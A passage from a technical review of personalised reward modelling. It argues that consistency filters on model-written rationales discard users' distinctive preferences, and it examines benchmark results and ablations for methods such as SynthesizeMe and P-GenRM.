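Annotators' guidelines also shape what they write. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes an earlier dataset, reports that annotators mentioned stylistic factors in only 5.9% of their explanations. The researchers see this as a sign that their instruction to focus on substance worked. The instruction may have changed how people chose, or only how they explained their choices, since people can be wrong about their own reasons. Either way, a low score for a rationale that mentions style is weak evidence that style played no part.

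Because of this objection, neither the 26–44% of flawed rationales nor the ceiling near 0.4 can be treated as an error rate without knowing how complete the lists are. Wang and colleagues hand-labelled 49 rationales for whether they correctly identified faults in the responses, and matching against human points usually agreed with those labels. This helps a little, but the sample is small and comes from a single dataset.

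Incomplete lists of human points are a much weaker explanation for the effects of training. The researchers used the same points before and after, so missing points can't by themselves explain why rationale consistency fell. DeepSeek-R1 also labelled the rationales for flaws and found more one-sided praise, and this test doesn't depend on how many points the annotators listed. If the human points were mostly arbitrary, rewarding models for matching them probably wouldn't have made their verdicts more accurate on other benchmarks.

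A scoring system can treat omissions more carefully. *EnGRICH* (2026) sorts each human point into one of three categories:

| Category | Condition |
|---|---|
| Match | The rationale includes every essential part of the point and gets it right |
| Incorrect | The rationale explicitly contradicts the point |
| Missing | Neither of the above |

A rationale that leaves out a point therefore gets a different label from one that contradicts it. In the French Revolution example, the model wrote that both answers were factually correct, which contradicts the human reviewer. If it had praised the structure without mentioning accuracy, the point would have been missing. The categories apply only to the human points, so they can't show whether a model's extra reasons are good.

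*Judging the Justification* assesses whether a rationale is valid and whether it supports the verdict, without using human reference explanations. This could give credit for a true reason that no annotator mentioned, but it relies on a model to recognise bad reasoning. When Wang and colleagues tried a simple version, asking models directly whether a rationale was correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 36 of their 49 labels and GPT-4o-mini with only 13. Gemini agreed with 45 when it could compare the rationale with human points. A more structured check may do better than one direct question.

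A builder can combine the two approaches by rejecting rationales that contradict a human point or misdescribe a response, and marking reasons that match no human point as unknown. People can read a sample of the unknown reasons to estimate how many are valid. For a dataset about individual users, the user who made the choice should ideally check the reasons given for it. If the rationale for Ines's choice is that she liked the friendly tone of the kettle answer, a professional annotator can confirm that the answer was friendly, but not that she picked it for that reason.

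## What the filter throws away

A consistency filter can also drop choices the user meant. If a model writes its rationale without seeing the label and has no information about the user, it can only predict what people in general would prefer. Most of its correct predictions will be for choices that most people would also make. The filter keeps those choices and tends to drop the ones that show how the user differs, which a personal dataset needs most.

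### A user who likes terse answers

Suppose Tomas has made 20 choices. In 12 he picked the response most people would prefer, and in the other eight he picked a terse answer where most people would want a fuller one. Suppose also that the model predicts the popular response 85% of the time, which is plausible because Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with HelpSteer3's annotators on 82% of pairs.

About 10.2 of the 12 ordinary choices pass the filter, but only 1.2 of the eight terse ones. Terse choices made up 40% of Tomas's record and make up about 11% of what is left. There is a 27% chance that none survive at all. In general, if a share $s$ of a user's choices go against common taste and the model follows common taste with probability $q$, the share after filtering is

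$$s' = \frac{s(1-q)}{s(1-q) + (1-s)q}$$

If $q$ is 50%, the filter leaves the share at 40%. The share falls to 22% if $q$ is 70% and to 3% if $q$ is 95%. A model that predicts the average person better therefore gives a less accurate picture of Tomas, unless it also has some information about him.

The persona writer would then get about ten examples of ordinary taste and one of terseness, and could reasonably treat the terse one as an exception. Even that example may have the wrong reason attached. The model might have picked the terse answer only because the longer one contained a mistake.

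### Measurements of the effect

This argument is based on how the procedure works. No one seems to have counted which of an individual's choices such a filter drops, but researchers have measured the same mechanism in self-training methods such as STaR.

*AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) counted how often a STaR-style loop trained on each question in a set of science problems. Over ten rounds, the loop used hard questions once or twice and easy ones 10 to 13 times. Across six datasets, 72% of the questions in the least-used quarter were still there three rounds later.

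*Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (Guo, Xi et al., 2025) reports a similar pattern in a model that answers mathematics questions about images. The original questions were spread fairly evenly over five levels of difficulty, but 51.1% of the answers that passed the filter came from the easiest level and almost none came from the hardest. With each round, questions the model always solved took up more of the training data. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) describes the same shift, in which solutions to difficult questions almost disappear.

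*DART-Math* (2024) reports that one filtered mathematics dataset had lost over half of the hardest questions, but also that models could solve more than 99% of a set of test problems with enough attempts. A model can reason its way to the answer to a hard math problem, but it can't tell from a single preference pair that a user likes terse answers. A rationale that fits the user's choice only after many attempts is therefore more likely to be a guess.

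The closest measurement for preferences concerns countries instead of individuals. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, took PRISM participants from seven countries and fine-tuned a separate reward model for each country. An existing reward model, $r_{\text{glo}}$, stood in for general taste. They treated a pair as distinctive if this general model disagreed with the participant's choice, and they gave each pair a weight in training:

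$$W = \min\big(e^{(r_{\text{glo}}(x,y_w) - r_{\text{glo}}(x,y_l))/\beta},\ 1\big)$$

A choice that the general model agrees with has a weight of 1. With $\beta = 1$, a choice that it opposes by one point has a weight of 0.37, and one that it opposes by three points has a weight of 0.05. When Oh and colleagues applied these weights to all the pairs, they were in effect using a soft consistency filter. The table gives average accuracy over the seven countries:

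| Training pairs | All test pairs | Distinctive test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All, equal weights | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| All, disagreements weighted down | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| All, disagreements weighted up | 56.6% | 46.7% |
| Disagreements only, equal weights | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Disagreements only, strongest weighted down | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| The same, with tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Giving disagreements less weight reduced accuracy on distinctive pairs by nine points, with a drop in all seven countries. Accuracy on all pairs fell by only one point, so a developer who watched that figure alone would hardly have noticed. Keeping only the disagreements produced a model that did worse than guessing overall. According to Oh and colleagues, a very high score on distinctive pairs may itself be a sign of bias.

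Ryan and colleagues also generated personas for PRISM participants, who had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot. GPT-4o-mini judged that 56.1% of the personas from the largest Llama model strongly matched the right person's statement, but 46–47% also matched a random other person's. Much of what these personas contained would fit almost anyone. The filter may have contributed to this, though people may also want similar things or describe them vaguely.

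### Benchmarks that select the other way

Ryan and colleagues tested their method on PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark they built by removing pairs that are too predictable. They filtered Chatbot Arena and PRISM in three steps:

| Step | Chatbot Arena pairs (users) | PRISM pairs (users) |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
| Keep users with at least five pairs | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
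| Keep pairs on which reasonable people could disagree | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Drop pairs on which five judges agree | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (720) |

GPT-4o-mini did the second step, after tuning raised its agreement with hand labels from 77% to 83%. In the last step, five language models judged each pair in both orders. This step removed about two thirds of the remaining Chatbot Arena pairs and over a third of the remaining PRISM pairs.

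The paper is ambiguous about which pairs the last step removes. Ryan and colleagues wanted to remove pairs with an obvious answer and pairs where the user had picked nonsense by accident or to cause trouble. That implies dropping every pair on which the judges are unanimous, whether or not their verdict matches the user's choice. But the paper also describes the unanimous verdicts as "100% accurate", which would mean dropping only the pairs where the verdict matches. If the filter drops all unanimous pairs, the benchmark also loses the choices that go most strongly against common taste.

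*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) uses a stricter screen for a different purpose. Its benchmark tests whether an assistant can judge when a remembered preference applies. Each of the 1,227 items contains a preference, a request, four candidate replies and two situations, only one of which is a situation where the preference should guide the answer. To check that the request and replies alone don't reveal the answer, Lu, Wu and Zhang show them to a Qwen model without the preference or either situation. They drop the item if the model picks the reply that follows the preference in at least two of three attempts.

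Applying each rule to Tomas's 20 pairs shows how much the choice of rule matters. The table assumes that every judge follows common taste 85% of the time, independently of the others:

| Rule | Ordinary choices kept | Terse choices kept | Terse share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 12 | 8 | 40% |
| Keep if the model predicts the choice | 10.2 | 1.2 | 11% |
| Drop if five judges are unanimous | 6.7 | 4.4 | 40% |
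| Drop if five judges unanimously match the user | 6.7 | 8.0 | 55% |
| Drop if a model predicts the choice more than once in three attempts | 0.7 | 7.5 | 91% |

PairPref's rule would make Tomas seem to want terse answers almost always. This is fine for testing whether models use context, but not for describing a user. In practice, judges tend to agree with one another, so the consensus rules would drop more pairs than the table shows.

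PersonalRewardBench filters both the pairs a method learns from and the pairs it predicts. Common taste predicts choices on contested pairs poorly, so $q$ is lower and the consistency filter distorts the mix less. Experiments on this benchmark therefore probably understate how much the filter would distort a user's raw history.

PairPref's results matter for anyone who recovers a dropped preference, because they show how models handle a preference once they have it. GPT-5.5 wrote the items, so they don't record real users' choices. When eight recent models wrote their own answers, they used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the scored pairs, but handled both situations properly in only 3.6% to 18.3%. In one item, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee has just enough credit for the self-serve urn, and Claude Opus 5 told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.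 Similarly, if a persona records only that Tomas likes terse answers, a model may apply that preference to questions where he wants detail.

### When dropping a choice is right

Some choices that fail the filter are mistakes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM where one person rated the same response to the same prompt on two occasions, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. A difference that large can easily change which of two responses scores higher. The researchers were looking for inconsistent ratings, so the 44 cases don't show how common such ratings are.

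Oh and colleagues give a statistical argument for distrusting the most surprising choices. If some labels are errors and others reflect real differences in taste, then the more strongly a label contradicts general opinion, the more likely it is to be an error. The argument is reasonable when a builder has no other information, but two studies of annotators suggest that unusual labels are often deliberate.

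*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators classified posts and highlighted the words that justified their decision. Most pairs of annotators who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive had highlighted mostly the same words, and some had highlighted exactly the same ones. They had read the post the same way but had different thresholds for calling it hateful. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested methods for removing careless annotators and found that they can remove people with minority opinions instead. Most careless annotators' labels looked statistically similar to those of good annotators.

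A filter that checks one pair at a time also doesn't count how many unusual choices the user has made. If someone with ordinary taste picks the wrong response by accident 10% of the time, they have about a 0.04% chance of going against common taste at least eight times in 20, so Tomas's terse choices are very unlikely to be accidents. For at least three unusual choices in ten, the chance is 7%, which is too high to rule accidents out. Similarly, in simulations, *NUTMEG* (2025), a method for separating real disagreement from careless labelling, needed more annotations to recover a group's opinions as the group became smaller. In a dataset about one person, the extra evidence has to come from that person.

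### Weighing a choice against the user's history

A builder can keep a doubtful choice but reduce its influence. Park, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *More Than What Was Chosen*, do this for shopping recommendations with conflict-aware direct preference optimization, or C-APO. It compares each choice with the customer's own history instead of with common taste:

1. Take a customer's past purchases, the item they bought next, and two random items they didn't buy.
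2. Have a language model write a reason why each item might suit the customer, and score from 1 to 7 how well the item follows from the history.
3. Rank the purchase first, then the unbought item with the higher score, then the other one.
4. Train a recommender to reproduce this ranking and write the reasons, with a weight on each comparison that depends on the scores.

For the purchase $c$ and an unbought item $h$, the weight is

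$$w_{c,h} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_h}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_h^2}}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is an item's score after a small trained network has adjusted it, $\sigma$ is the network's estimate of the uncertainty, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When both uncertainties are 1, the weight is 0.08 if the purchase scores 3 and the other item scores 5, and 0.92 if the scores are swapped.

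Conflicts were common. Roughly 30% of purchases did not follow logically from the customer's history, according to the language model's scores. In five product categories, at least one of the two random items outscored the purchase 32% to 40% of the time. If the scores were unrelated to what people bought, this would happen about 67% of the time, ignoring ties. The scores are informative, but a filter that dropped every conflict would discard about a third of the purchases.

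A smaller weight can either reduce or increase a purchase's influence. With a single unbought item, the loss is $-\log\sigma\big(w_{c,h}(g_c - g_h)\big)$, where $g$ is the reward that the recommender implicitly gives an item. When the two rewards are equal, a comparison with a weight of 0.3 pushes them apart 30% as hard as one with a weight of 1. Once the purchase's reward is four points higher, it pushes almost four times as hard, because the smaller weight shrinks the gap inside the sigmoid. Oh and colleagues put their weights outside the logarithm, so a given weight reduces the push by the same proportion whatever the gap.

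In practice, C-APO's weights were mild. Park and colleagues plot average weights of only about 0.47 to 0.53 against the higher-scoring of the two unbought items, for score gaps of up to about half a point in either direction. Against the other item, which scored one to two points below the purchased item, the average weights were about 0.55 to 0.60. The weighted version still generally made better recommendations than the same ranking without weights. In an online test, customers clicked on 15.0% of its recommendations, compared with 13.6% for a model that also showed reasons but had no preference training. Those two models differ in both training and weights, so the test doesn't isolate the weights' effect.

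Comparing Tomas's choices with his own history would be fairer to him than comparing them with common taste. After he had made several terse choices, another would no longer look like a mistake. But his first few might still look like mistakes, and so might the first signs of a real change in his taste. The reported results don't show whether C-APO serves customers with unusual tastes better.

### Choosing among the examples that pass

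Filtering also leaves some sources with many more surviving examples than others. Hasan, Foust and colleagues (2026), in *From Valid to Useful*, address this with DA-RSIR, a method for recommenders that generate extra training data for themselves. The recommender extends a real purchase history with invented purchases, and continues only while it still ranks one of the customer's later real purchases near the top. An existing method trains on every sequence that passes this check. DA-RSIR limits how many each customer's history can contribute:

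1. Divide the 20 attempts for each history into two groups of ten.
2. Run the recommender ten times with random parts of its network switched off, and measure how much its predictions for the invented purchases vary.
3. If more than three sequences in a group pass the check, rank them by this disagreement and keep one each from the low, middle and high ranges.

When Hasan and colleagues retrained the recommender from scratch, DA-RSIR beat keeping every sequence in all 24 comparisons, though by small margins. In one test on beauty products, the customer's real next purchase appeared in the top ten 8.67% of the time when they kept every sequence, 8.79% when they kept three at random from each group, and 8.86% when they chose the three by disagreement. More than half of the gain therefore came from keeping only three per group, and the differences between ways of choosing the three were modest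 compared with the variation between runs.

Limiting the number of rationales kept per pair would help with Tomas's data too. If the model writes four rationales for each of his pairs, about 41 rationales for the ordinary choices and five for the terse ones pass the check, so the terse share is again 11%. Keeping at most one rationale per pair raises the terse share to 24%. But about half of the terse pairs would have no passing rationale, and DA-RSIR can't recover anything that failed the check.

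Guo and colleagues tested several ways to restore the balance in self-training. With eight attempts per question, ordinary filtering gave an average accuracy of 41.0% after five rounds:

| Change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Keep at most four correct answers per question | 41.8% |
| Repeat the correct answers to hard questions | 42.8% |
| Make extra attempts at hard questions | 42.5% |
| Restart from partway through a correct solution | 42.3% |

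Repetition worked best here, but it is riskier for preferences, where a rationale that passes the filter for an unusual choice may be a lucky guess. Koh and colleagues found a related problem even in reasoning tasks. When they favoured harder questions, flawed reasoning behind correct answers increased by 9% on average. Their final method mixes in easier questions while the model is weak. It had the best accuracy on all six benchmarks and used 58.6% less computation on average than the most accurate alternative.

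### Getting dropped choices back

SynthesizeMe already includes one possible remedy, which is to run the filter a second time with the persona in the prompt. This helps only if the persona includes the missing taste. Suppose Tomas's persona mentions terse answers, and the model then predicts 70% of his terse choices and 80% of the others. The terse share of the kept examples rises to 37%, close to the true 40%. If the persona describes ordinary taste instead, and the model follows it 95% of the time, the share falls to 3%.

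Ryan and colleagues tested the second pass only indirectly, by comparing prompts that contained only examples with prompts that also contained a persona. Adding the persona did not consistently improve accuracy. Because the persona affects both the selection of examples and the final prediction, the comparison can't show whether the second pass recovered any unusual choices.

If the model were shown the label after a failed attempt, more pairs would be recovered, but passing the filter would be much weaker evidence that the reason is right. The builder can instead keep the failed pairs and give them to the persona writer without rationales. The writer could then see that Tomas chose the terse response in eight of 20 pairs, even if the model had explained only one of those eight choices.

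Asking the user again can separate accidental choices from unusual tastes. If Tomas has a 90% chance of picking the response he really prefers, he will repeat a genuine terse choice 90% of the time and an accidental one only 10% of the time, so a repeat multiplies the odds that the choice was genuine by nine. The builder should wait before asking again and hide the earlier answer. The inconsistent ratings in PRISM suggest that such checks are worthwhile, but nobody seems to have tested them for recovering pairs that a consistency filter would discard.

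Auditing the rejected pairs needs no new data from users, although this also seems to be untested. The builder can start with each user's pass rate. On average, 11 of Tomas's 20 pairs would pass, compared with 17 for someone with ordinary taste, for whom the chance of 11 or fewer passing is only about 0.1%. A low rate could reflect either unusual taste or carelessness, so the next step is to look for a pattern in the rejected choices. Tomas's would nearly all favour the shorter response, whereas careless choices should show no consistent preference.

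The builder should then group the rejected pairs by topic. If Tomas's terse choices all concern recipes and household repairs, the persona should limit the preference to those subjects. With only a few pairs per topic, the pattern may be a coincidence, and asking again about one or two of them would be a quick check.

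## Measuring whether the filtered data help

The direct way to test whether filtered examples help predict a user's choices is to give them to a model and count its correct predictions on new pairs. This test is needed because a dataset can pass every check on its rationales and still not improve predictions. Ryan and colleagues ran this test for SynthesizeMe on PersonalRewardBench, their benchmark of contested pairs from Chatbot Arena and PRISM.

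### SynthesizeMe's results

The table gives accuracy in percent with Llama 3.3 70B, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain judge with no information about the user | 56.7 ± 4.1 | 54.4 ± 1.2 |
| Judge with a memory of the user | 57.6 ± 4.1 | 54.2 ± 1.2 |
| Judge with the persona only | 53.7 ± 4.1 | 53.8 ± 1.3 |
| Judge with the filtered examples only | 62.0 ± 4.0 | 57.8 ± 1.3 |
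| Judge with both | 62.0 ± 4.0 | 57.0 ± 1.3 |
| Fine-tuned reward model | 71.5 ± 5.1 | 63.5 ± 1.7 |
| Fine-tuned reward model with personas | 72.2 ± 5.3 | 64.0 ± 1.7 |

The memory baseline imitates ChatGPT's memory feature. A model writes one to five insights about the user after each earlier conversation, and the judge gets the whole list. The paper's headline gain of 4.4 points on Chatbot Arena is SynthesizeMe's improvement over this baseline. Its improvement over the plain judge is 5.3 points.

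With this model, examples improved accuracy, but adding a persona to them didn't improve it further. A persona alone did slightly worse than no information, though the difference was within the margin of error. Personas helped Llama 3.1 8B more. On Chatbot Arena, they raised its accuracy from 53.7% to 57.4%, while examples alone raised it to 55.1%. Its accuracy reached 61.6% with both, using a persona-writing prompt optimised for the 70B model instead of its own. Llama 3.2 3B hardly benefited from personas, examples or both.

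The intervals for the judges are probably too narrow. The Chatbot Arena percentages are consistent with 284 test pairs for the reward models but 568 judgments for the prompted judges, which suggests that each judge was given every pair in both orders. Two judgments of the same pair are not independent, and counting each pair once would widen the intervals to almost 6 points. Even with the published intervals, the gain over the plain judge is about 5.3 ± 5.7 points if the errors are independent. Both methods were tested on the same pairs, so a paired comparison would be more precise, but the paper doesn't include one for these results. PRISM has about ten times as many test pairs, and the gain there, 3.4 points, is well outside the margin of error.

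The fine-tuned reward model was given no information about who was choosing, but it beat every prompted Llama judge after training on tens of thousands of other choices from the same datasets. On Chatbot Arena, adding personas raised its score from 203 correct pairs to 205. A builder who has thousands of pairs from similar users should therefore train an ordinary reward model first and use its score as the baseline.

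Ryan and colleagues also tried seven models from other families. SynthesizeMe beat the plain judge in 12 of 14 comparisons, and both exceptions were Gemini 2.5 models on Chatbot Arena. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 68.1% to 66.4% there, but rose from 56.5% to 57.8% on PRISM. These were single runs, and the drop on Chatbot Arena was ten judgments out of 568. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google may have tuned Gemini on the public Chatbot Arena data. The plain Gemini judge beat Llama 70B with SynthesizeMe by six points on Chatbot Arena but had no such advantage on PRISM. Using a better judge therefore helped more on Chatbot Arena than adding information about the user.

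More data per user seemed to help on Chatbot Arena, where accuracy rose by about 0.8 points for each extra pair, up to 15. But accuracy at each number of pairs was measured only on users with at least that many, so the mix of users changes along with the amount of data. Accuracy did not rise in the same way on PRISM, where extra pairs often come from the same conversation.

### Whether the personas fit their owners

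Ryan and colleagues compared personas with what PRISM participants said they wanted. The match rate rose with model size, from 26.5% for Llama 3B to 50.2% for Llama 8B and 56.1% for Llama 70B. The match rate for a random other person was 46% to 47% with the two larger models.

For the 70B model, a persona is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely to strongly match the right person as a stranger. If there is a 50% chance that a persona belongs to a given person, a strong match raises that to about 55%. Many Chatbot Arena personas were also generic. When Ryan and colleagues clustered them, the largest groups were "Analytical Depth" with 93 personas and "Structured Information" with 82, while "Humor and Playfulness" had eight.

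Another experiment raises doubts about how much the rationales matter. Ryan and colleagues built complete prompts with one model and gave them to another. GPT-4o-mini predicted PRISM choices better with prompts from Llama 3B than with none. Yet Llama 3B's own accuracy on PRISM was 51.7%, so its consistency filter must have kept pairs almost at random, and the personas it wrote rarely matched the users they described. The users' earlier choices may account for most of the improvement. This evidence is only suggestive, because the validation step also helped select the examples.

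### P-GenRM and a rerun of SynthesizeMe

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, train a generative reward model that writes a new persona for each request instead of one fixed persona per user. Training has three stages:

1. **Fine-tuning on filtered examples.** OpenAI's o3 model gets a user's earlier choices and any stated wishes. It writes a persona suited to the current request, turns it into weighted criteria and scores both responses. Rejection sampling removes some of these outputs, though the paper doesn't state the rule. The student model learns from the rest.
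2. **Reinforcement learning.** The student writes its own evaluations without the stated wishes. It earns 1 point for scoring the chosen response higher, and up to 0.5 points if a judge model finds that its criteria cover what the user said they wanted. Where users had said nothing, a model supplies likely wishes.
3. **Harder pairs.** Training continues with a growing share of difficult pairs and a reward for the verdict only.

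To make a prediction, the finished model can write several evaluations for the same user and average the scores. It can also add evaluations based on similar users, whom it finds by sorting all users into 50 groups.

Zhang and colleagues used the same benchmark and reran SynthesizeMe with Llama 3.1. Their ± figures are standard errors over five runs, so a 95% interval would be more than twice as wide. Repeating the runs can't reduce the uncertainty from having few test pairs.

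| Method | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 56.4 ± 2.2 | 57.0 ± 2.1 | 52.0 ± 0.5 | 54.0 ± 0.8 |
| Judge with earlier choices | 58.5 ± 1.5 | 58.7 ± 2.1 | 56.2 ± 0.5 | 57.1 ± 0.8 |
| Judge with SynthesizeMe | 61.1 ± 2.0 | 63.1 ± 1.9 | 54.7 ± 0.9 | 58.2 ± 0.6 |
| Judge with P-GenRM's first-stage prompt | 62.2 ± 1.4 | 65.6 ± 1.6 | 58.3 ± 0.5 | 61.6 ± 0.7 |
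| Fine-tuned reward model | 67.2 ± 2.1 | 71.1 ± 1.7 | 63.3 ± 0.6 | 63.4 ± 0.8 |
| P-GenRM | 72.7 ± 1.9 | 73.4 ± 1.7 | 65.3 ± 0.6 | 66.2 ± 0.8 |

SynthesizeMe beat the plain judge in all four columns, and again with Qwen3-8B and o3 as judges, by 0.8 to 6.1 points. This is good evidence that the complete method helps, especially since it comes from a group that was promoting a competing method.

The second row is the most useful for judging the rationales, because that judge saw the user's earlier choices without any reasons. SynthesizeMe scored 2.5 and 4.5 points higher than that judge on Chatbot Arena. On PRISM, it scored 1.1 points higher with the larger model but 1.5 points lower with the smaller one. None of these differences is twice its standard error. The comparison is also uneven, since P-GenRM's prompts contain three earlier choices and SynthesizeMe's can contain many more. The rationales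 may add something to the choices, but these results don't establish that they do.

P-GenRM did better than the fine-tuned reward model in every column. Averaging 16 evaluations for the user and eight for similar users raised the 8B version to 75.9% on Chatbot Arena and 68.1% on PRISM. In the ablation, fine-tuning on the filtered examples raised the 8B model from 56.4% to 66.8% on Chatbot Arena, and the later stages added another six points. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the examples that rejection sampling removed, or on the full unfiltered set, so it is unknown how much of the ten-point gain from fine-tuning came from the filter.

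The model does use information about the individual. Its accuracy fell from 72.7% to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and from 65.3% to 57.7% on PRISM when it used eight similar users instead of the user's own choices.

A preliminary test with o3 on 15% of the PRISM data suggests that asking users how the AI should answer may work as well as inferring a persona for them. The inferred persona raised accuracy from 62.4% to 64.0%, and the user's own description raised it to 64.2%. Combining both with the user's ratings of what mattered to them gave 66.2%.

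### Two tasks where personas did not help

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with a confusingly similar name but a different kind of pair. It uses 2,830 questions, each with a list of what the person asking needed to know. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and another that deliberately avoided it. The answer that followed the list counts as preferred, and no user chose between the two.

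Human raters gave the preferred answers 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the person's needs, and the others 1.4 to 1.5. The answers were closer in general quality, but not equal. On society and culture questions, for instance, helpfulness averaged 4.97 for preferred answers and 4.30 for the others. This gap may help explain why general reward models often scored 60% to 75% with no information about the user. Gemini 3 Flash had the best result without that information, 75.9%. It scored 98% to 99% when given the list of needs, so the pairs are easy to judge when the person's needs are known.

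The benchmark includes a method labelled SynthesizeMe, but the paper describes no rationales for choices and no filter. Instead, a language model summarised each person's past questions as a persona, which was given to a reward model as extra input. Adding the persona lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons, by up to 2.5 points. This is evidence against adding summaries of past questions to a reward model, but it provides little evidence on whether filtered rationales help.

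In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) ran the released SynthesizeMe package on a harder task. Each method had to pick one of 64 explanations, written by a language model, of why a product or business would suit a particular user. The score was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a text's wording appears in the same order in a reference. The reference was a review-style explanation by the user. SynthesizeMe learns from a user's earlier choices, which the researchers constructed by pairing generated explanations and labelling the one with the higher ROUGE-L as preferred.

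A Llama 8B judge then used the persona to run a knockout tournament among the 64 candidates. Its picks achieved only 1% to 2% of the possible improvement over a random candidate. A judge without the persona did better on Amazon reviews (0.203 versus 0.196) and about the same on Yelp and Google reviews.

Small gains in pairwise accuracy can almost disappear in this format, where a judge has to find one response among many. Suppose a fairly good judge prefers the best candidate to any rival 60% of the time, which is close to SynthesizeMe's accuracy on Chatbot Arena. The best candidate has to win six rounds, so it wins the tournament with probability $0.6^6 \approx 4.7\%$, compared with 1.6% for a random pick.

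Further personalisation could also add little, because the model had already seen the user's profile when it wrote the candidates. When the researchers gave each user another user's fitted parameters or examples, the scores of the trained methods changed by at most 0.0008. These methods had mostly learned what reference texts look like in general. P-GenRM, by contrast, did much worse without the user's own choices.

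| Test | What the model chooses between | What counts as correct | What SynthesizeMe learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalRewardBench | Two responses from chatbots | The user's recorded choice | The user's earlier choices |
| Personalized RewardBench | An answer written to meet a list of needs and one written to avoid it | The answer that meets the needs | Past questions, with no rationales or filter |
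| Product explanations | 64 candidates already written for the user | Shared wording with the user's own text | Pairs labelled by shared wording |

Only PersonalRewardBench resembles predicting a user's choices between AI responses. Poor results on the other tests show that the gains on PersonalRewardBench may not carry over to choosing among many responses that already suit the user, though they don't contradict those gains.

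### Separating the filter from everything else

SynthesizeMe and P-GenRM both change several things at once. A builder who wants to know whether the filter was worthwhile has to change one at a time. The four studies made few of the comparisons this requires:

| Comparison | What it measures | Which of the four ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered set against full set | Whether better reasons make up for lost pairs | None |
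| Filtered set against a random subset of equal size | Whether it matters which examples the filter keeps | None |
| The same pairs with and without rationales | Whether reasons add anything to labels | Zhang and colleagues, approximately |
| The user's own data against another user's | Whether the data are personal | Zhang and colleagues, with similar users; *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, for trained methods |
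| Users with unusual tastes scored separately | Whether the average hides a loss | None directly; Zhang and colleagues averaged over groups |
| Pairs where content and style disagree | Whether the model learned the wrong feature | None with users' choices; *Personalized RewardBench* checked for style shortcuts |
| Responses the finished model favours | Whether better predictions lead to better answers | All except Ryan and colleagues, but never for filtered against unfiltered data |

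Work outside these four only partly fills the gap. Tsai and colleagues compared filtered with unfiltered explanations of product ratings but did not include a random subset of equal size as a control. PARROT's ablation also lacks this control.

The builder should prepare each set twice, once with rationales and once with labels only. Suppose the results on new pairs look like this:

| | All pairs | Filtered pairs | Random pairs, same number |
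|---|---|---|---|
| With rationales | 63% | 62% | 59% |
| Labels only | 62% | 60% | 59% |

The filtered subset scores three points higher than the random subset when the examples include rationales, and one point higher when they don't. So about one point comes from which choices the filter kept, and the other two probably come from better rationales. But using every pair gives 63%, so discarding pairs hurt more than the filter helped. The obvious next version would keep all the pairs and attach rationales only to those that passed the filter.

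For a fair comparison, the filtered set and the random subsets should differ only in how their pairs were chosen. Each random subset should contain as many pairs per user as the filtered set, and the builder should draw several, because one may be unusually good or bad. If the builder uses validation pairs to pick the best of ten filtered sets, the builder should also pick the best of ten random subsets in the same way.

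If two methods give different predictions on 20% of pairs and one is three percentage points more accurate, a test needs about 1,700 independent pairs to detect that difference 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. With Chatbot Arena's 284 pairs, the test would reliably detect only a difference of seven points or more. PRISM's total is large enough, but many of its pairs come from the same conversation, so they aren't independent. To account for this, the builder should calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole users instead of single pairs.

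### Users with unusual tastes

A consistency filter tends to drop the choices that set a user like Tomas apart, and average accuracy can rise even when predictions for such users get worse. Suppose the filter raises accuracy from 60% to 63% for the 90% of users with ordinary tastes and lowers it from 55% to 45% for the other 10%. The average still rises, from 59.5% to 61.2%.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to checking for this. They sorted the PRISM data into groups of 18 to 930 samples with similar inferred preferences. When every group was given equal weight, P-GenRM's accuracy was 65.2%, almost the same as its 65.3% overall, while the 70B reward model's fell from 63.4% to 60.6%. This suggests that the ordinary reward model was less accurate for small groups. But small groups don't necessarily have unusual tastes, and P-GenRM's accuracy still varied between groups from 58% to 75%.

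A more direct method, used in Oh and colleagues' study of seven countries, is to report accuracy both on all test choices and on the distinctive ones, which a general reward model gets wrong. The builder should also group users by how often their earlier choices differed from the general model's predictions, using the unfiltered records for the count.

Swapping data between users is another useful check. If a model predicts Tomas's choices as well from Ines's examples as from his own, it has learned the task in general and nothing specific to Tomas. The swap should use random users as well as similar ones, because similar users share some of his tastes.

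### Content against style

PersonalRewardBench is poorly suited to detecting confusion between content and style. Its filter used GPT-4o-mini to reject pairs in which a response was factually wrong, which removed most cases like Ines's cake recipe, where accuracy and formatting favor different responses.

Ma and colleagues checked whether style alone could identify the preferred answers in Personalized RewardBench. A simple classifier that saw only the frequencies of words such as "the" and "of" picked the preferred answer 61% to 65% of the time. They conclude that style alone can't reliably separate the answers, but several of the reward models they tested scored no higher than the classifier. More reassuringly, when a model rewrote every answer in different words, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points. The rewriting kept the meaning, but it may also have kept the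 length and structure.

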